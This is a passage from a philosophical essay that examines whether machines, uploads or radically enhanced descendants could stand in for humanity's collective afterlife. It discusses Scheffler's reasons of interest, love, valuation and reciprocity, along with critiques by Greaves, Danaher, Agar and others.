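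Some people may love their own community more than humanity. Westerink discusses the political philosopher Avner De-Shalit, who thinks we care about later members of our community because they will carry on our ideas and customs, and so extend our "spiritual existence". De-Shalit expects this concern to fade as later members become less like us. Scheffler points to people who work on cures for everyone, but Westerink objects that this shows only that some people care about humanity as a whole.

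Westerink defends Scheffler with a different case. The only people in the world belong to two communities that are sometimes rivals. A meteorite is about to destroy the first, but its members can warn the second to flee. Westerink expects most people to think that the doomed community has a reason to want the other to survive. That seems likely, but the warning would also save many lives, and someone can want that without loving humanity. In a better case, the second community would be safe from the meteorite but would become infertile unless the first sent a cure. If the doomed community would still want to send it, its members presumably care about more than their own way of life and their neighbours' safety.

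Wallace, in a paper in *Inquiry*, says that people who love humanity love it in an enriched sense, as the species together with the meanings it has sustained. He thinks that we might also care that there are creatures who respond to values at all, whether or not they share ours. He treats this concern as part of our attachment to humanity.

Crocker and Wallace both emphasise culture, but only Wallace includes it in what we love about humanity. Crocker takes reasons of love to be affection for our species because it is ours, and he connects culture with the other three reasons. On Wallace's view, the kidnapped children's descendants would have lost much of what we love about humanity, even though they would be as human as we are. The aliens who learned *Hamlet* would have kept much of our culture, though they would be a different species from the one that produced it.

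Wallace also denies that loving humanity gives us reasons to be concerned directly about individual future people. A football supporter who wants her club to outlive her needs there to be players in a hundred years, but that doesn't mean she cares about their lives at home. Someone who loves humanity in this way could also want machines to be happy, since her love of humanity is not a concern for any individual's happiness. Wallace even allows that love of humanity and concern for individuals could conflict among humans, if the conditions that met most people's basic needs turned out to be bad for culture.

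### Reasons of valuation

Besides humanity, people value many things that could not outlast it. Scheffler mentions beautiful singing, graceful dancing, friendship, family celebrations, jokes and acts of kindness. The conservative disposition therefore gives anyone who values such things reasons to want later generations.

Westerink distinguishes two losses. If humanity ended, musicians would no longer make great music, and people would no longer enjoy it. The second loss includes the end of valuing itself, which Scheffler also wants to continue. Meijers and Wolters note that there would also be no new things of value, and they quote Scheffler's conclusion that "the future of humanity is the future of value". This is true only if nobody else who can value things comes along. The conclusion applies to the infertile world, but it does not show that a successor would be a poor substitute.

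Westerink responds to Cholbi's example of people who value childhood without wanting to remain children. A person who enjoys dinner with her friends may want the evening to end eventually, but she wants such dinners to keep happening. Similarly, people who value childhood may hope there will always be children.

This argument defends the conservative disposition, but it may also support the case for machine successors. If someone values warm family celebrations in general, other beings might have families and celebrate with them. But if she values Passover as her grandparents kept it, the successors would have to learn it from people who kept it, and perhaps share some of their beliefs. The more particular the thing a person values, the less likely a stranger could carry it on.

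### Reasons of reciprocity

Later generations depend on us because we affect what resources they will have, how they will live and whether they will exist at all. Our dependence on them is less obvious, since they cannot affect the past. Meijers and Wolters explain that Scheffler thinks we depend on them in two ways. We need them in order to be confident in the value of our activities, and their imminent disappearance would distress us deeply. He thinks this mutual dependence gives us reasons of reciprocity to look after them.

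Scheffler relies on John Rawls's idea that people have a deep tendency to return the good that others do them. Westerink's example is a son who looks after his mother in her old age because she looked after him. To return a good, people have to grow up in conditions that foster this tendency and notice that someone has benefited them. Scheffler doubts that most of us have noticed that future generations benefit us.

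Meijers and Wolters doubt that mutual dependence produces non-moral reasons. People who return favours may do so partly because they think they ought to. The comparison with the mother is also weak, because she chose to make sacrifices for her son, whereas future people do not choose to exist for our benefit.

Later people may, however, do some things for us deliberately. Crocker observes that common sense does not allow the future to benefit the past, yet we treat the wishes of the dead as binding. If Amy leaves money for veterinary research, her executors should spend it on that because she wanted them to. Later people who honour our wishes or finish our work are doing something more like returning a favour. But reciprocity of this kind still depends on our already having wishes and work that matter to us. Greaves therefore treats reciprocity as an addition to reasons of interest, and love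 of humanity as a special case of valuation. Meijers and Wolters suggest that love may be the most basic of the four reasons.

### Does Scheffler justify our concern?

Greaves compares the four reasons with what she calls the standard account, a broadly utilitarian version of the beneficence view. She takes 10¹⁶ to be a fairly conservative estimate of the number of future people. If something raises the chance of imminent extinction by 0.00001 per cent, the expected loss is

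10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁹ lives,

or a billion. Greaves considers this roughly as bad, in terms of welfare, as an event that wipes out 10 per cent of the population throughout the next century.

Scheffler complains that the standard account treats all our reasons as matters of moral duty and relies on sympathy to motivate us. Greaves thinks he overstates both problems. A utilitarian can say that the world will be far better if future generations flourish, and that everyone has some reason to promote the good, without adding that anyone has a duty to do so. Some utilitarians reject the idea of moral obligation. Greaves concedes that J. J. C. Smart may have thought utilitarians were moved only by sympathy, but she thinks John Stuart Mill and most others had a more sophisticated view of psychology.

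Greaves mainly objects that Scheffler describes our concern without justifying it. Saying that we love humanity means little more than that we would be distressed if something destroyed it. Someone who wonders why she should worry about future generations can also wonder why she should love humanity, or why it matters whether there is beautiful singing after her death. Greaves grants that the description may be useful, because people may be readier to act on a concern once they realise they have it. Scheffler makes a similar point in *Meaning and Value Across the Generations*, where he worries that a sense of moral obligation will not motivate enough people to deal with threats such as climate change and nuclear proliferation.

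Scheffler can reply that attachments do justify actions. A woman who spends every Sunday at the hospital because her friend is a patient there has a good reason to go. But some attachments are mistaken. A man's devotion to a criminal gang does not justify what he does for it. As Meijers and Wolters put it, we have reasons to protect what we value insofar as we are right to value it. Scheffler's argument therefore depends on humanity being worth loving, and Meijers and Wolters are not certain that anyone can explain why it is without some moral commitment.

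Greaves has found a gap here, though one could fill it without appealing to total welfare. Frick would say that humanity has final value, and Wallace could point to the meanings that humanity has sustained. Greaves instead traces our love of humanity to a recognition that future generations matter. She gives the same explanation for why we value the things that would make future lives good and why we take satisfaction in work that protects future people. On this reading, the reasons of interest, love and valuation are real, but they all come from the facts that utilitarians already cite.

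Scheffler and the utilitarian both want a long series of flourishing human generations, so it is hard to tell who is right without considering non-human successors. On Greaves's explanation, we ought to feel the same about any beings whose lives mattered as much as those of human successors, but Bennett did not, and Scheffler doubts that most of us would. Greaves could answer that nothing justifies preferring human successors, and Bennett did call his own preference "unprincipled". But she would then be criticising people's love of humanity, when she had set out to explain it.

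Meijers and Wolters worry more about how strong the four reasons are. People in rich countries may have non-moral reasons to reduce poverty elsewhere, but these are trivial compared with how bad and wrong poverty is. Scheffler's reasons to prevent extinction might be trivial in the same way. But they do not depend on solving the puzzles of population ethics. Meijers and Wolters suggest that Scheffler may be indifferent to how many people there are, as long as they flourish. If so, the enormous numbers of digital people that some longtermists expect would give him no attachment-based reason to prefer a future full of machines.

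### Are reasons of interest selfish or redundant?

Greaves presents Scheffler with a dilemma about reasons of interest. On the most natural reading, these are prudential reasons, the selfish kind that Wolf and Frankfurt had in mind. She finds it "somewhat grotesque" to pay much attention to how much better someone feels while cycling to work or hanging out the laundry when quadrillions of people may never get the chance to live.

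Scheffler rejects this reading. He says we have an interest in the survival of future generations partly because they matter to us, and denies that they matter to us solely because we have that interest. Greaves finds the reply obscure. She thinks reasons of interest add nothing to reasons of love and valuation if he means that future generations matter *to us*, and nothing to the standard account if he means that they simply matter.

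Scheffler's reply answers the charge of selfishness. A mother whose son is dangerously ill has a great deal at stake, because her life will go badly if he dies. But that is only because she loves him, and it would be grotesque to save him for the sake of her own happiness. Greaves is right, though, that her stake in his survival gives her no further reason to love him.

The mother's interest in her son's survival may still give other people a reason to help. Her friends can want him to live for her sake as well as for his. Meijers and Wolters suggest something similar about humanity. If justice requires us to protect people's ability to pursue their own conceptions of the good life, and they need future generations to do so, we may owe it to our contemporaries to keep humanity going. So reasons of interest are not redundant, even though each person's interest depends on something she already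 cares about.

A reason of interest can come from caring about something other than humanity. The philosopher needs readers because she is attached to philosophy. Scheffler, in a sentence quoted by Meijers and Wolters, says that if humanity's survival did not already matter to us, we would not have "as great an interest" in it, which suggests that we would still have some. Someone indifferent to humanity but devoted to mathematics could have a reason of interest to want mathematicians, and machines might serve her purposes.

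Greaves also questions whether future generations make our lives more valuable. Given that there will be future generations, it may well be better to live in a way that takes them into account, but it does not follow that our lives are better than they would have been without them. People in the infertile world might find other things to live for, and it is unclear how to compare a good life by their standards with a good life by ours. She also doubts that wanting to be needed is healthy, and mentions mindfulness as an alternative. This doubt applies best to people who want to be indispensable, and less to the philosopher, who only wants someone to read her.

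In *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, Metz (2016) accepts Scheffler's claim that we reasonably care more about future humanity than about ourselves and our loved ones, but he defends it differently. He reads Scheffler as saying that a meaningful life depends on contributing to the well-being of later humans. Many critics have replied that doing good for oneself or one's loved ones is enough. Metz thinks our attachment to humanity counts, rather than our contribution to it.

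Metz's claim fits reasons of love better than reasons of interest. An old man who can no longer do anything for posterity might find the end of humanity as terrible as a cancer researcher would. The difference between attachment and contribution also matters for successors, because a person could contribute to the well-being of conscious machines as easily as to that of humans, whereas an attachment to humanity does not transfer to whoever comes next. But some people are attached to projects that aim to contribute something. An engineer wants her bridges to keep people safe, and her love of humanity would not console her if nobody ever crossed them.

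### People who lack the attachments

A woman might understand all of this and still feel nothing at the prospect of human extinction. Hiller points out that in his first book on the subject, Scheffler tries to convince readers that they already value future people, rather than arguing from first principles that future people are valuable. So Scheffler would probably ask her what else she cares about. If she loves jazz, she has a reason of valuation to want there to be musicians after she dies, whatever she feels about humanity.

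Scheffler thinks that even if the woman values nothing that will outlast her, she still has some reasons to preserve humanity, which he calls attachment-independent. According to Fanciullo, they derive from the value of humanity itself, and not just from the goodness of future lives. Meijers and Wolters describe them as weaker than attachment-based reasons. These reasons resemble a stranger's reasons to help preserve the family's rug. The woman presumably has at least a reason not to cause humanity's end, just as she has a reason not to hurt other people's friends.

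Meijers and Wolters argue that Scheffler has now accepted a simple axiology, though he dislikes the idea. If everyone has reason to want humanity to flourish, a world where it flourishes is presumably better than one where it does not. Scheffler might answer that he is saying only that humanity is worth preserving, not ranking every possible population. Wallace distinguishes relational and non-relational ways of understanding humanity's independent value. If that value holds only for those who stand in some relation to humanity, such as belonging to it, it would still hold for the woman even if she felt nothing, because she is human. It perhaps would not hold for a visitor from another planet who felt nothing.

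She may also have reasons of beneficence, for which Scheffler leaves room, and reasons of justice towards neighbours who do care about the future. All of these could be good reasons to prevent an empty Earth, but they would give her much less reason to prefer human successors to machines that flourished equally. To have that preference, she would have to think that humanity has a value the machines could not share, or that her neighbours would find the machines a poor replacement.

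### What each reason demands of a successor

One can derive requirements for non-human successors from Scheffler's reasons by asking what would have to continue for each reason to be satisfied. Scheffler wrote about human successors and did not list these requirements himself.

Reasons of interest require someone to take up our projects, use what we make or appreciate it. Whether the successor has to be human depends on the project, as the philosopher and the engineer show. Reasons of love require humanity itself, so they are the hardest for anyone else to satisfy. Wallace's version requires the species and its culture, whereas Bennett's allows for descendants of a different species. Reasons of valuation require that the practices we value continue and that there be beings who value them. Reasons of reciprocity require mutual dependence. A successor would have to need something from us, and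 our confidence in our activities, or our peace of mind, would have to depend on the successor.

| Reason | What a successor must provide | Must the successor be human? |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | Someone to take up, use or appreciate what we do | Only where a project serves human needs |
| Love | Humanity itself | Yes for Wallace; for Bennett, descent from humans may be enough |
| Valuation | The practices we value, and beings who value them | Only where a practice depends on being human |
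| Reciprocity | Mutual dependence between them and us | No, but we must depend on them because of something we already care about |

The chain of generations does not need its own row, because a break in it affects each reason differently. The philosopher can tolerate a gap of some centuries if her readers eventually find her books. Crocker likewise thinks the last generation before such a gap would not despair if they knew later people would recover what they had made. A ritual that people learn by taking part might not survive a gap at all. Love of humanity might survive one, if Crocker is right about the clones, but Scheffler would regard a new population with no links to us as a poor sort of survival.

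Crocker's crash-landed aliens satisfy many reasons of interest and valuation, because they give the philosopher readers and continue the study of *Hamlet*. They also depend on the last humans to teach them, and the humans depend on them to feel that teaching is still worthwhile. But they cannot satisfy reasons of love, since humanity still ends, and they may have no use for a safer bridge. This explains why Crocker expects them to be a considerable comfort and why Scheffler could still deny that they would be as good as our own survival.

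Crocker asks what would happen if artificial intelligence preserved and extended our culture instead. He thinks the answer depends almost entirely on whether artificial consciousness is possible. This is plausible for reasons of valuation, because a machine that stored every recording of a song without hearing any of them would not enjoy music. It is less plausible for reasons of love, since a conscious machine would be no more human than an unconscious one.

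The caregiver robots in Scheffler's discussion of the infertile world do far worse. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* discusses how far successors could depart from humanity and still console us, and reports that Scheffler did not think such robots would be enough. But he introduced them only to keep the last humans comfortable in old age. They did not read philosophy or sing, and nothing suggested that they would carry on anything after the last patient died, so his view of them tells us little about machines that would do these things.

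## Descendants who gradually cease to be human

Jonathan Bennett wanted there to be animals descended from members of his own species, but he did not ask that they remain human, so his wish could come true even if humans disappeared. Each generation might lovingly raise children who differed slightly from their parents, until the people alive no longer belonged to our species. Since no single generation would have ended humanity, it is hard to say what anyone should regret.

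Evolution could change our descendants so much that they cease to be human, over hundreds of thousands of years. People could bring about the same change faster by choosing their children's genes, putting implants in their brains, or copying their minds to computers ("uploading"). CSER's *Should we rage rage against dying mites* points out that technology advances on a far shorter timescale than natural selection.

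### The argument from gradual change

Someone might argue as follows that we have reason to value even the last of these descendants:

1. Each generation differs only slightly from the one before it.
2. If the next generation differs only slightly from one's own, one has reason to value it.
3. So the first generation has reason to value the second, the second has reason to value the third, and so on.
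4. So the first generation has reason to value the last.

The first three steps are plausible. Parents will not love their daughter less because she has sharper eyesight than any human before her, and she will probably learn their songs.

The fourth step follows only if the relation is transitive, meaning that if A has reason to value B and B has reason to value C, then A has reason to value C. Ancestry is transitive, since an ancestor of one's ancestor is also one's ancestor, but mutual understanding is not. English-speaking children have always understood their parents, yet few English speakers today can read *Beowulf*.

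The first generation would never meet the last even if the last were still human, so Scheffler's requirement of acquaintance is not the main obstacle to the fourth step. People in the first generation could still want the last to exist if it would carry on things they value.

After enough small changes, it might carry on very few of them. Suppose that each generation drops 5 per cent of what the previous one cared about, and that old attachments are as likely to go as new ones. After a hundred generations, the share of the first generation's attachments that survives is

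0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or less than 1 per cent. Nobody can measure attachments this precisely, and some may never disappear. But small losses between neighbours can clearly add up to an almost total loss.

A defender of the argument could avoid relying on transitivity by judging every generation from the first generation's point of view. The first generation has reason to value the second, and a slight difference cannot matter, so if it has reason to value any generation, it has reason to value the next. This is a sorites argument, like the argument that a single grain of sand must be a heap because taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. That conclusion is false, even though nobody can say which grain made the difference. Similarly, the first generation's reason might weaken slightly at each step without disappearing at any particular one.

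Reasons can sometimes also pass along a series through concern for others. A mother who sees no value in her son's music may still want him to find an audience because she loves him. Likewise, the first generation might want the third to thrive for the second's sake. But this reason would become very weak if it had to pass through a hundred generations. It would also extend to anything our descendants came to love, whether or not it descended from us.

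### A series of five generations

Imagine that our descendants change in four stages. Each "generation" below stands for several centuries of people, and each has also lost everything the earlier ones lost.

| Generation | What it loses | What its members are like |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing | Humans much like us |
| Second | Membership of our species | Genetic changes mean they could not have children with people like us |
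| Third | Ageing | They stay healthy for a thousand years |
| Fourth | Living bodies | They replace their bodies and brains bit by bit with machinery, and finally run on computers |
| Fifth | Our culture | Human books, songs and jokes no longer interest them |

The last change need not trouble the fourth generation much, though it looks abrupt. The fourth generation may by then have arts suited to minds without bodies, and may seldom read *Hamlet*. If the fifth generation carries on these new arts, the fourth has good reason to value its successors.

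All four of Scheffler's reasons favour the first generation, as they would any human successors who learned from us. Most of these reasons weaken or disappear by the fifth generation, but at different points. Wallace's love of humanity is for the species and the meanings it has sustained, so part of what he loves is gone in the second generation. Bennett might be content with the second and third generations, but he wanted animals, and the fourth generation are not animals. Reasons of valuation partly survive the loss of bodies, since an upload could still enjoy humour, though it would have difficulty with physical activities such as dancing. These reasons mostly fail in the fifth generation, because its members value things unknown to us.

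Our reasons of interest are satisfied surprisingly well when the change is gradual. An engineer's bridges will have kept people safe for centuries before anyone gives up their body, and a philosopher will have had readers for four generations. If Kauppinen is right that further generations eventually add nothing to the point of an activity, the fifth generation's indifference may barely reduce our confidence in our work. For the same reason, we hardly depend on the fifth generation, so we have little reason of reciprocity to care about it.

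The order of the losses also matters. If our culture had disappeared first, the second generation would have resembled the descendants of Crocker's kidnapped children, who are human but know nothing of what we made.

### A peaceful replacement

The philosopher Joshua Glasgow describes a shorter series in *Should We Care About The Preservation Of Our Species?*, a 2015 commentary for the public radio station WKMS. Mutants appear among us, and we admire them instead of fighting them. They have many children, and their traits dominate whenever they mate with ordinary humans. Eventually the two groups can no longer interbreed, and the mutants become a new species, *Homo clooneyus*. Ordinary humans lose their enthusiasm for having children, and the last couple die smiling because they know a better kind has followed them.

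Nobody suffers in this story, and everyone acts voluntarily. Glasgow argues that if we cannot object to what happens, it is hard to see why we should care if artificial intelligence replaces our species. He thinks the only meaningful difference is that people engineer the machines in a laboratory but produce the mutants by accident. In theory, the machines and the mutants could end up indistinguishable.

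Glasgow argues against the belief that a species matters in itself. He thinks harm to individuals matters a great deal, but that the loss of any species, considered "in a vacuum", is neither good nor bad. Attachment-based reasons do not require the belief he rejects. He says he is happy that we are here instead of the Neanderthals, but a Neanderthal could have had good reason to hope her own people would continue. His story also assumes that the last humans no longer want human children, which removes one of the attachments that might have made them sad.

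The inference from mutants to machines is weaker than it looks, because attachments often depend on a thing's history. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, borrow an example from the philosopher Thomas Hurka in which a man has no reason to favour a cloned replica of his wife, even one with all her good qualities, because he and the replica share no history. The first mutants grow up with human parents and marry human spouses. Newly built machines could resemble them in every other way but lack this history, so someone could consistently accept the mutants and object to the machines. She would need a different objection to machines that had also grown up among us.

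Glasgow argues more convincingly that humans radically altered by enhancement could still be able to have children with us, and so belong to our species, yet be much less like us than some machines would be. A person who mainly wants someone to go on reading *Middlemarch* should then prefer those machines to those humans.

He also asks whether we would want to stop at a slightly better species or go on to replace ourselves with seven superintelligences, one per continent, that feel only ecstasy. Many people who would not mind the mutants would presumably be reluctant to go that far. Their reactions could be consistent, because their reasons for preserving humanity could weaken gradually as its successors become less human.

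### Agar's defence of a human life

The philosopher Nicholas Agar once defended parents' freedom to enhance their children, but later criticized more ambitious enhancement proposals. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that the value of experiences is relative to a species, and that this gives us a strong reason to remain human. He still accepts moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement, which he defines in *Thoughts about our species’ future* (2010) as changing people so that their traits and abilities go far beyond what humans can achieve today.

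According to Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, Agar's main objection is that we have no evidence that radically enhanced beings would share our values, relationships or culture. Bostrom, however, expects them to still enjoy quantum physics and chess. Bronstein sides with Agar, remarking that although apes are our relatives, few humans take great joy in picking lice out of each other's hair.

Agar is especially worried about what he calls transformative change. *Human Enhancement and the Story of Job* (Agar and McDonald 2017) defines this as a change that significantly alters the value a person places on their experiences or achievements. In *Truly Human Enhancement*, Agar illustrates it with the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people as they sleep. The victims keep their memories but acquire alien values. They can no longer love, yet they think life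 is enormously better and try to convert everyone else. Their enthusiasm gives us no reason to join them. Agar thinks we should likewise judge radical enhancement by the values we have now, even if we would be glad of it afterwards.

Chess is a less sinister example. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could evaluate 200 million positions per second. Agar thinks that if every player had a brain chip with this ability, they would lose the experience of developing a talent over time, and the game would lose its point. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that more brilliant descendants could find problems hard enough for them. That may be true, but it only shows that the descendants would not be bored, whereas Agar is asking what people today have reason to want.

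The reviewer also points out that someone with Agar's views in the eighteenth century could have condemned modern computers as a radical enhancement. Agar could answer that computers have not been transformative in his sense, because we still admire Descartes' mathematics. But then he must accept that some enormous increases in ability leave our values intact, so he cannot reject an enhancement merely because it is large.

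Agar mostly considers adults who change a great deal at once. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, proposes that humanity reach radical enhancement through moderate enhancements over successive generations. No one may change by more than a moderate amount from a baseline taken at age two or later. The larger changes must therefore happen before birth or in infancy, when a child has few values to lose. Each generation would decide whether to continue, and would have to stop if the only available next step were radical. Brennan counts uploading as radical, so members of a later generation could not simply copy themselves to a computer.

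Brennan considers the objection that humanity as a whole would lose something even if no individual did. He concedes that our enhanced descendants might feel no closer to us than we feel to *Homo erectus*, an extinct ancestor of ours. Even if our species had evolved from theirs just three to five hundred years ago, he thinks, we would still look to *Homo sapiens* for our cultural, scientific and philosophical history. He accepts the loss for the sake of making humanity better.

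This answer is candid, but the argument from gradual change still fails. Brennan gives some reason to think that nobody in the series has to lose their own values, but the first generation's attachments could still disappear. The option of stopping may not protect those attachments either, because people deciding whether to take the fiftieth step would judge it by their own values and might not miss what the first generation loved.

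### Could some machines be among "us"?

So far we have treated the last generation as a successor to humanity. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, argues that some artificial intelligences might instead be some of us, depending on what sort of thing we are. He compares animalism, the theory that each of us is a human organism, with the psychological approach, the theory that each of us is a mind or self. Many people think that if surgeons moved your brain, and your mind with it, to another body, you would have changed bodies. This supports the psychological approach.

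An animalist could say that we end when *Homo sapiens* does. But many writers on existential risk want "us" to include at least some of our evolutionary descendants, so Sauchelli considers a wider version, on which any living organism with the right relation to *Homo sapiens* is one of us. That relation might involve both descent from the species and the ability to appreciate and develop our culture. This version would include the second and third generations but exclude all computers.

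Sauchelli finds an awkward consequence of the wider version. Suppose the environment deteriorates and people can survive only by gradually replacing everything except their brains or nervous systems with artificial parts. An animalist would have to call this our extinction, even if the procedure worked and people later returned to bodies like ours. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would disagree.

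On the psychological approach, whether a digital system can be one of us depends on what minds require. If consciousness needs living tissue, a purely digital system cannot. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. If they are right, a machine with consciousness and the appropriate connections among its memories, plans and character might be one of us. Sauchelli doubts that present systems qualify, because he is not convinced that the relevant kind of consciousness is possible in digital form.

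If some machines counted as some of us, we would not necessarily go extinct when *Homo sapiens* did. Sauchelli imagines machines that try to save humans from an environmental catastrophe and fail. We would ordinarily call this extinction with successors, but on the functionalist version of the psychological approach, some of us would have survived. A takeover that killed every human could still be a catastrophe for the people who died. The psychological approach also implies that we could cease to exist while our bodies lived on, if something broke the connections that sustain everyone's memories.

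People could therefore disagree about when we go extinct in the five-generation series. Someone who takes "we" to mean the species would say the second generation, and an animalist of the wider sort would say the fourth. A functionalist might say we never do.

Sauchelli's argument works better for uploads than for machines that people build from scratch, because an upload could have the memories and character of someone who is already one of us, while a new machine would have only its own. If having a suitable mind were enough to make the machine one of us, every conscious alien with such a mind would be one of us too.

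It is also unclear how much depends on who counts as "us". *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* explains that Agar separates the metaphysical question of whether we persist from the question of what makes our continued existence meaningful or valuable. A functionalist might count the fifth generation among us even though it cares for nothing we love, and machines that were not among us might preserve much of what we love.

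### How much change does conservatism allow?

Humans are, as Scheffler says, a creative species with a history of change, so anyone attached to humanity is attached to something that was always going to change. But she does not have to welcome every change.

G. A. Cohen, whose essay influenced Scheffler, was wary of enhancement. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, discuss his example of a man who keeps replacing defective parts of his flesh, including some of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes. Cohen called this "a ghastly scenario". He did not even want to remove all our bad features, since he thought traits such as envy might be part of what makes humans the creatures we cherish.

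Cohen did allow for change elsewhere. He wanted All Souls College in Oxford to keep its identity without staying exactly the same. Pugh and colleagues observe that plumbing and electricity improved the college without threatening its identity, whereas a glass tower in the main quad would have been a rude intervention. They think many enhancements are more like the plumbing. In their examples, Edward takes drugs that give him thirty more years without ageing, and Charles takes a drug to reduce the pathological envy that is ruining his marriage. A conservative could approve of both decisions, because ageing destroys abilities that people value and envy may destroy the marriage.

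Danaher goes further in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement* and argues that enhancement may be essential to maintain our current values. If he is right, someone might accept the third generation's long lives on conservative grounds. Other reasons can also outweigh the conservative ones. Cohen thought justice always outweighs them, and Pugh and colleagues add that we should change human nature if that were the only way to save the species.

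Pugh and colleagues suspect that conservative reasons often depend on history. Most people would refuse to destroy Michelangelo's *David* so that he could make a better statue from the material, but they would object less if he wanted to destroy a statue he had just finished. In *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, the same philosophers suggest that we may favour humanity because we share a biological and cultural history that has produced many good things. On this view, an enhancement would be objectionable if it ruptured that history or cut our ties with other humans. They think an enhancement is more likely to do this if it suddenly takes people far beyond the normal human range, but they admit that it is unclear how to recognise a rupture.

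This test has trouble with gradual change. No generation in the series of five has to break with its parents, so the test might permit every step, and therefore the whole change. It can rule out changes that are too fast, but it does not obviously limit how far they go. Someone who values particular things will also want to know whether those things survive to the end.

If creativity alone were enough, Bennett should have been satisfied with inventive creatures that evolved from octopuses. So even if we value human creativity most of all, it isn't enough that the fifth generation, with its strange new arts, is as creative as anyone. Human inventors usually respond to what earlier people made, as jazz musicians improvise on tunes they know. The fourth generation's arts may have grown out of ours in this way. The fifth generation's arts would then be remotely connected to ours, even if nobody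 remembered it.

It is hard to say how much comfort we should take from a connection like that. An Old English poet might have been pleased to learn that people would still speak English a thousand years later, and sorry that so few of them could read his poems. His attachment to the poems would have given him a reason to copy them out and teach them to his grandchildren, but little reason to stop the grandchildren from inventing new words. People who value what humans have made have a similar reason to help later generations understand it, whatever else those generations change about themselves.

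## Machines made as offspring

The uploads in the fourth generation began life as ordinary people, but we could also build new minds from scratch and think of them as our children. In an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, the android Data builds a daughter called Lal and becomes close to her. When a design fault kills her, he copies her memories into his brain. The writers invite us to sympathise with Data because wanting a child makes him seem more human. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that we should try to be more like Data, since making artificial children could make our lives more meaningful.

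The idea of machines as our children is not new. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined a future in which humanity's "own artificial progeny" had usurped it. Danaher's proposal is less drastic, since people could keep having human children and build artificial ones as well.

### Danaher's argument

Danaher calls a thing artificial if people make it, directly or indirectly, according to some plan. A smartphone is a clear example. A cow is a borderline one, because farmers have bred cows selectively for thousands of years. Lal counts because a human made the android who made her. Artificial offspring need not have a childhood or a bond with a parent, but they must perceive the world much as we do and care about similar things. They should also be less prone than we are to disease and infirmity. His argument goes like this:

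1. The collective afterlife is an important source of meaning in our lives.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to sustain what gives our lives meaning.
3. So we have reason to pursue projects that make a collective afterlife more likely.
4. Creating artificial offspring is more likely to secure a collective afterlife of the right kind than having biological offspring.
5. So we have reason to pursue the creation of artificial offspring.

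The first step comes from Scheffler, and Danaher admits that the argument probably won't move readers who don't share Scheffler's reactions to the end of humanity. The second step gives a prudential reason, one about how well our own lives go. It doesn't create an obligation, and moral reasons could outweigh it. Danaher stresses that, for his purposes, the fate of the offspring matters because of how it affects us.

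This sounds like the selfish kind of reason that Greaves found grotesque. A couple may want a child partly to give their lives meaning, and few people would object if they also loved the child. But it would be disturbing to make conscious beings solely to make our own work feel less futile. The argument is easier to accept if the makers would also care about the machines for their own sake.

The fourth step is the most controversial. It combines a modest claim, that artificial offspring could provide a collective afterlife, with a bolder one, that they might do so better than human children. If people are going to have both, even fragile machines could be useful as insurance. Suppose humans have a 90 per cent chance of surviving some long period, machines have a 60 per cent chance, and the two chances are independent. These numbers are imaginary, but on them the chance that at least one group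 survives is

1 − (0.1 × 0.4) = 0.96.

Building the machines might also endanger humans, a risk that Danaher acknowledges. If it lowered our own chance of survival to 80 per cent, the chance that somebody survived would be

1 − (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.92.

This is still higher than 90 per cent, but humans would be twice as likely to die out. Whether we should accept this trade-off depends on how good a substitute for us the machines would be.

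### From "human" to "human-like"

For Scheffler, the collective afterlife consists of human lives. In his paper, Danaher redefines it as the continued existence of "human-like beings", in conditions roughly equivalent to ours, after one's death, and says that this change is his own. In an earlier post for IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology, he obscured the difference by describing Scheffler's own idea as the survival of "beings like us".

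Danaher uses the infertile world to argue that our reactions to the end of humanity are about human-like beings. People there would despair even though most of the children who were never born would have had no close connection with them. So future generations must matter because of something the whole population shares, not because of biological parenthood. He thinks this is more likely to be "rough phenotypic equivalence" than membership of *Homo sapiens*, which he finds implausible. An organism's phenotype is its observable traits, as opposed to its genes. He has in mind ways of thinking, values, projects, and a willingness to preserve and build on our knowledge and art.

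The infertile world does not support this conclusion, because the people it lacks would all have been human and would also have shared much of our way of life. Our despair could be about either loss, and the table separates the two.

| | They share our ways of life | They do not share our ways of life |
|---|---|---|
| **They are human** | Ordinary later generations | Descendants of the children whom aliens kidnap in Crocker's example |
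| **They are not human** | Artificial offspring, or Crocker's crash-landed aliens | Intelligent creatures that evolve from octopuses and know nothing of us |

In the infertile world, we compare ordinary later generations with nobody. To find out whether being human matters, we would have to compare those generations with successors who share our ways of life but are not human.

A woman with no relatives in her village might still be distressed to learn that everyone will soon abandon it. Her distress would show that she cares about more than her family, but she might not be equally happy if strangers with the same habits settled in a similar village somewhere else.

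Danaher also leaves out history when he contrasts genes with ways of life. Bennett cared about descent, but he need not have thought our genes were special, just as the owner of the family rug does not think its wool is special. An appeal to history might even help Danaher, because machines that we had made and taught would be more closely connected to us by history than Crocker's aliens are.

Scheffler's explanations of why people would lose heart also offer Danaher some support. A novelist in the infertile world will have no future readers, and a tradition will have no one to carry it on. Neither explanation requires the readers or heirs to be human. But Danaher does not discuss the footnote in which Scheffler denies that all we want is for our values to survive.

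Danaher asks the reader to imagine that the next generation will consist entirely of beings like Data, and that a meteor or a computer virus will wipe them out thirty days after the reader dies. He expects this to cause despair similar to that caused by Scheffler's original scenario, and he concludes that we can be equally invested in an artificial afterlife.

This test has the same fault as the doomsday scenario. It is horrible for any conscious beings to die suddenly, so our reaction might have nothing to do with the machines carrying on after us. In a better version, the last machines would wear out after long and happy lives, and nobody would build any more. If that prospect still upset us, it would be good evidence that machines could provide some kind of collective afterlife, but not that they were as good as humans, because we would again be comparing a future with machines to a future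 with nobody.

### Are sturdier successors better?

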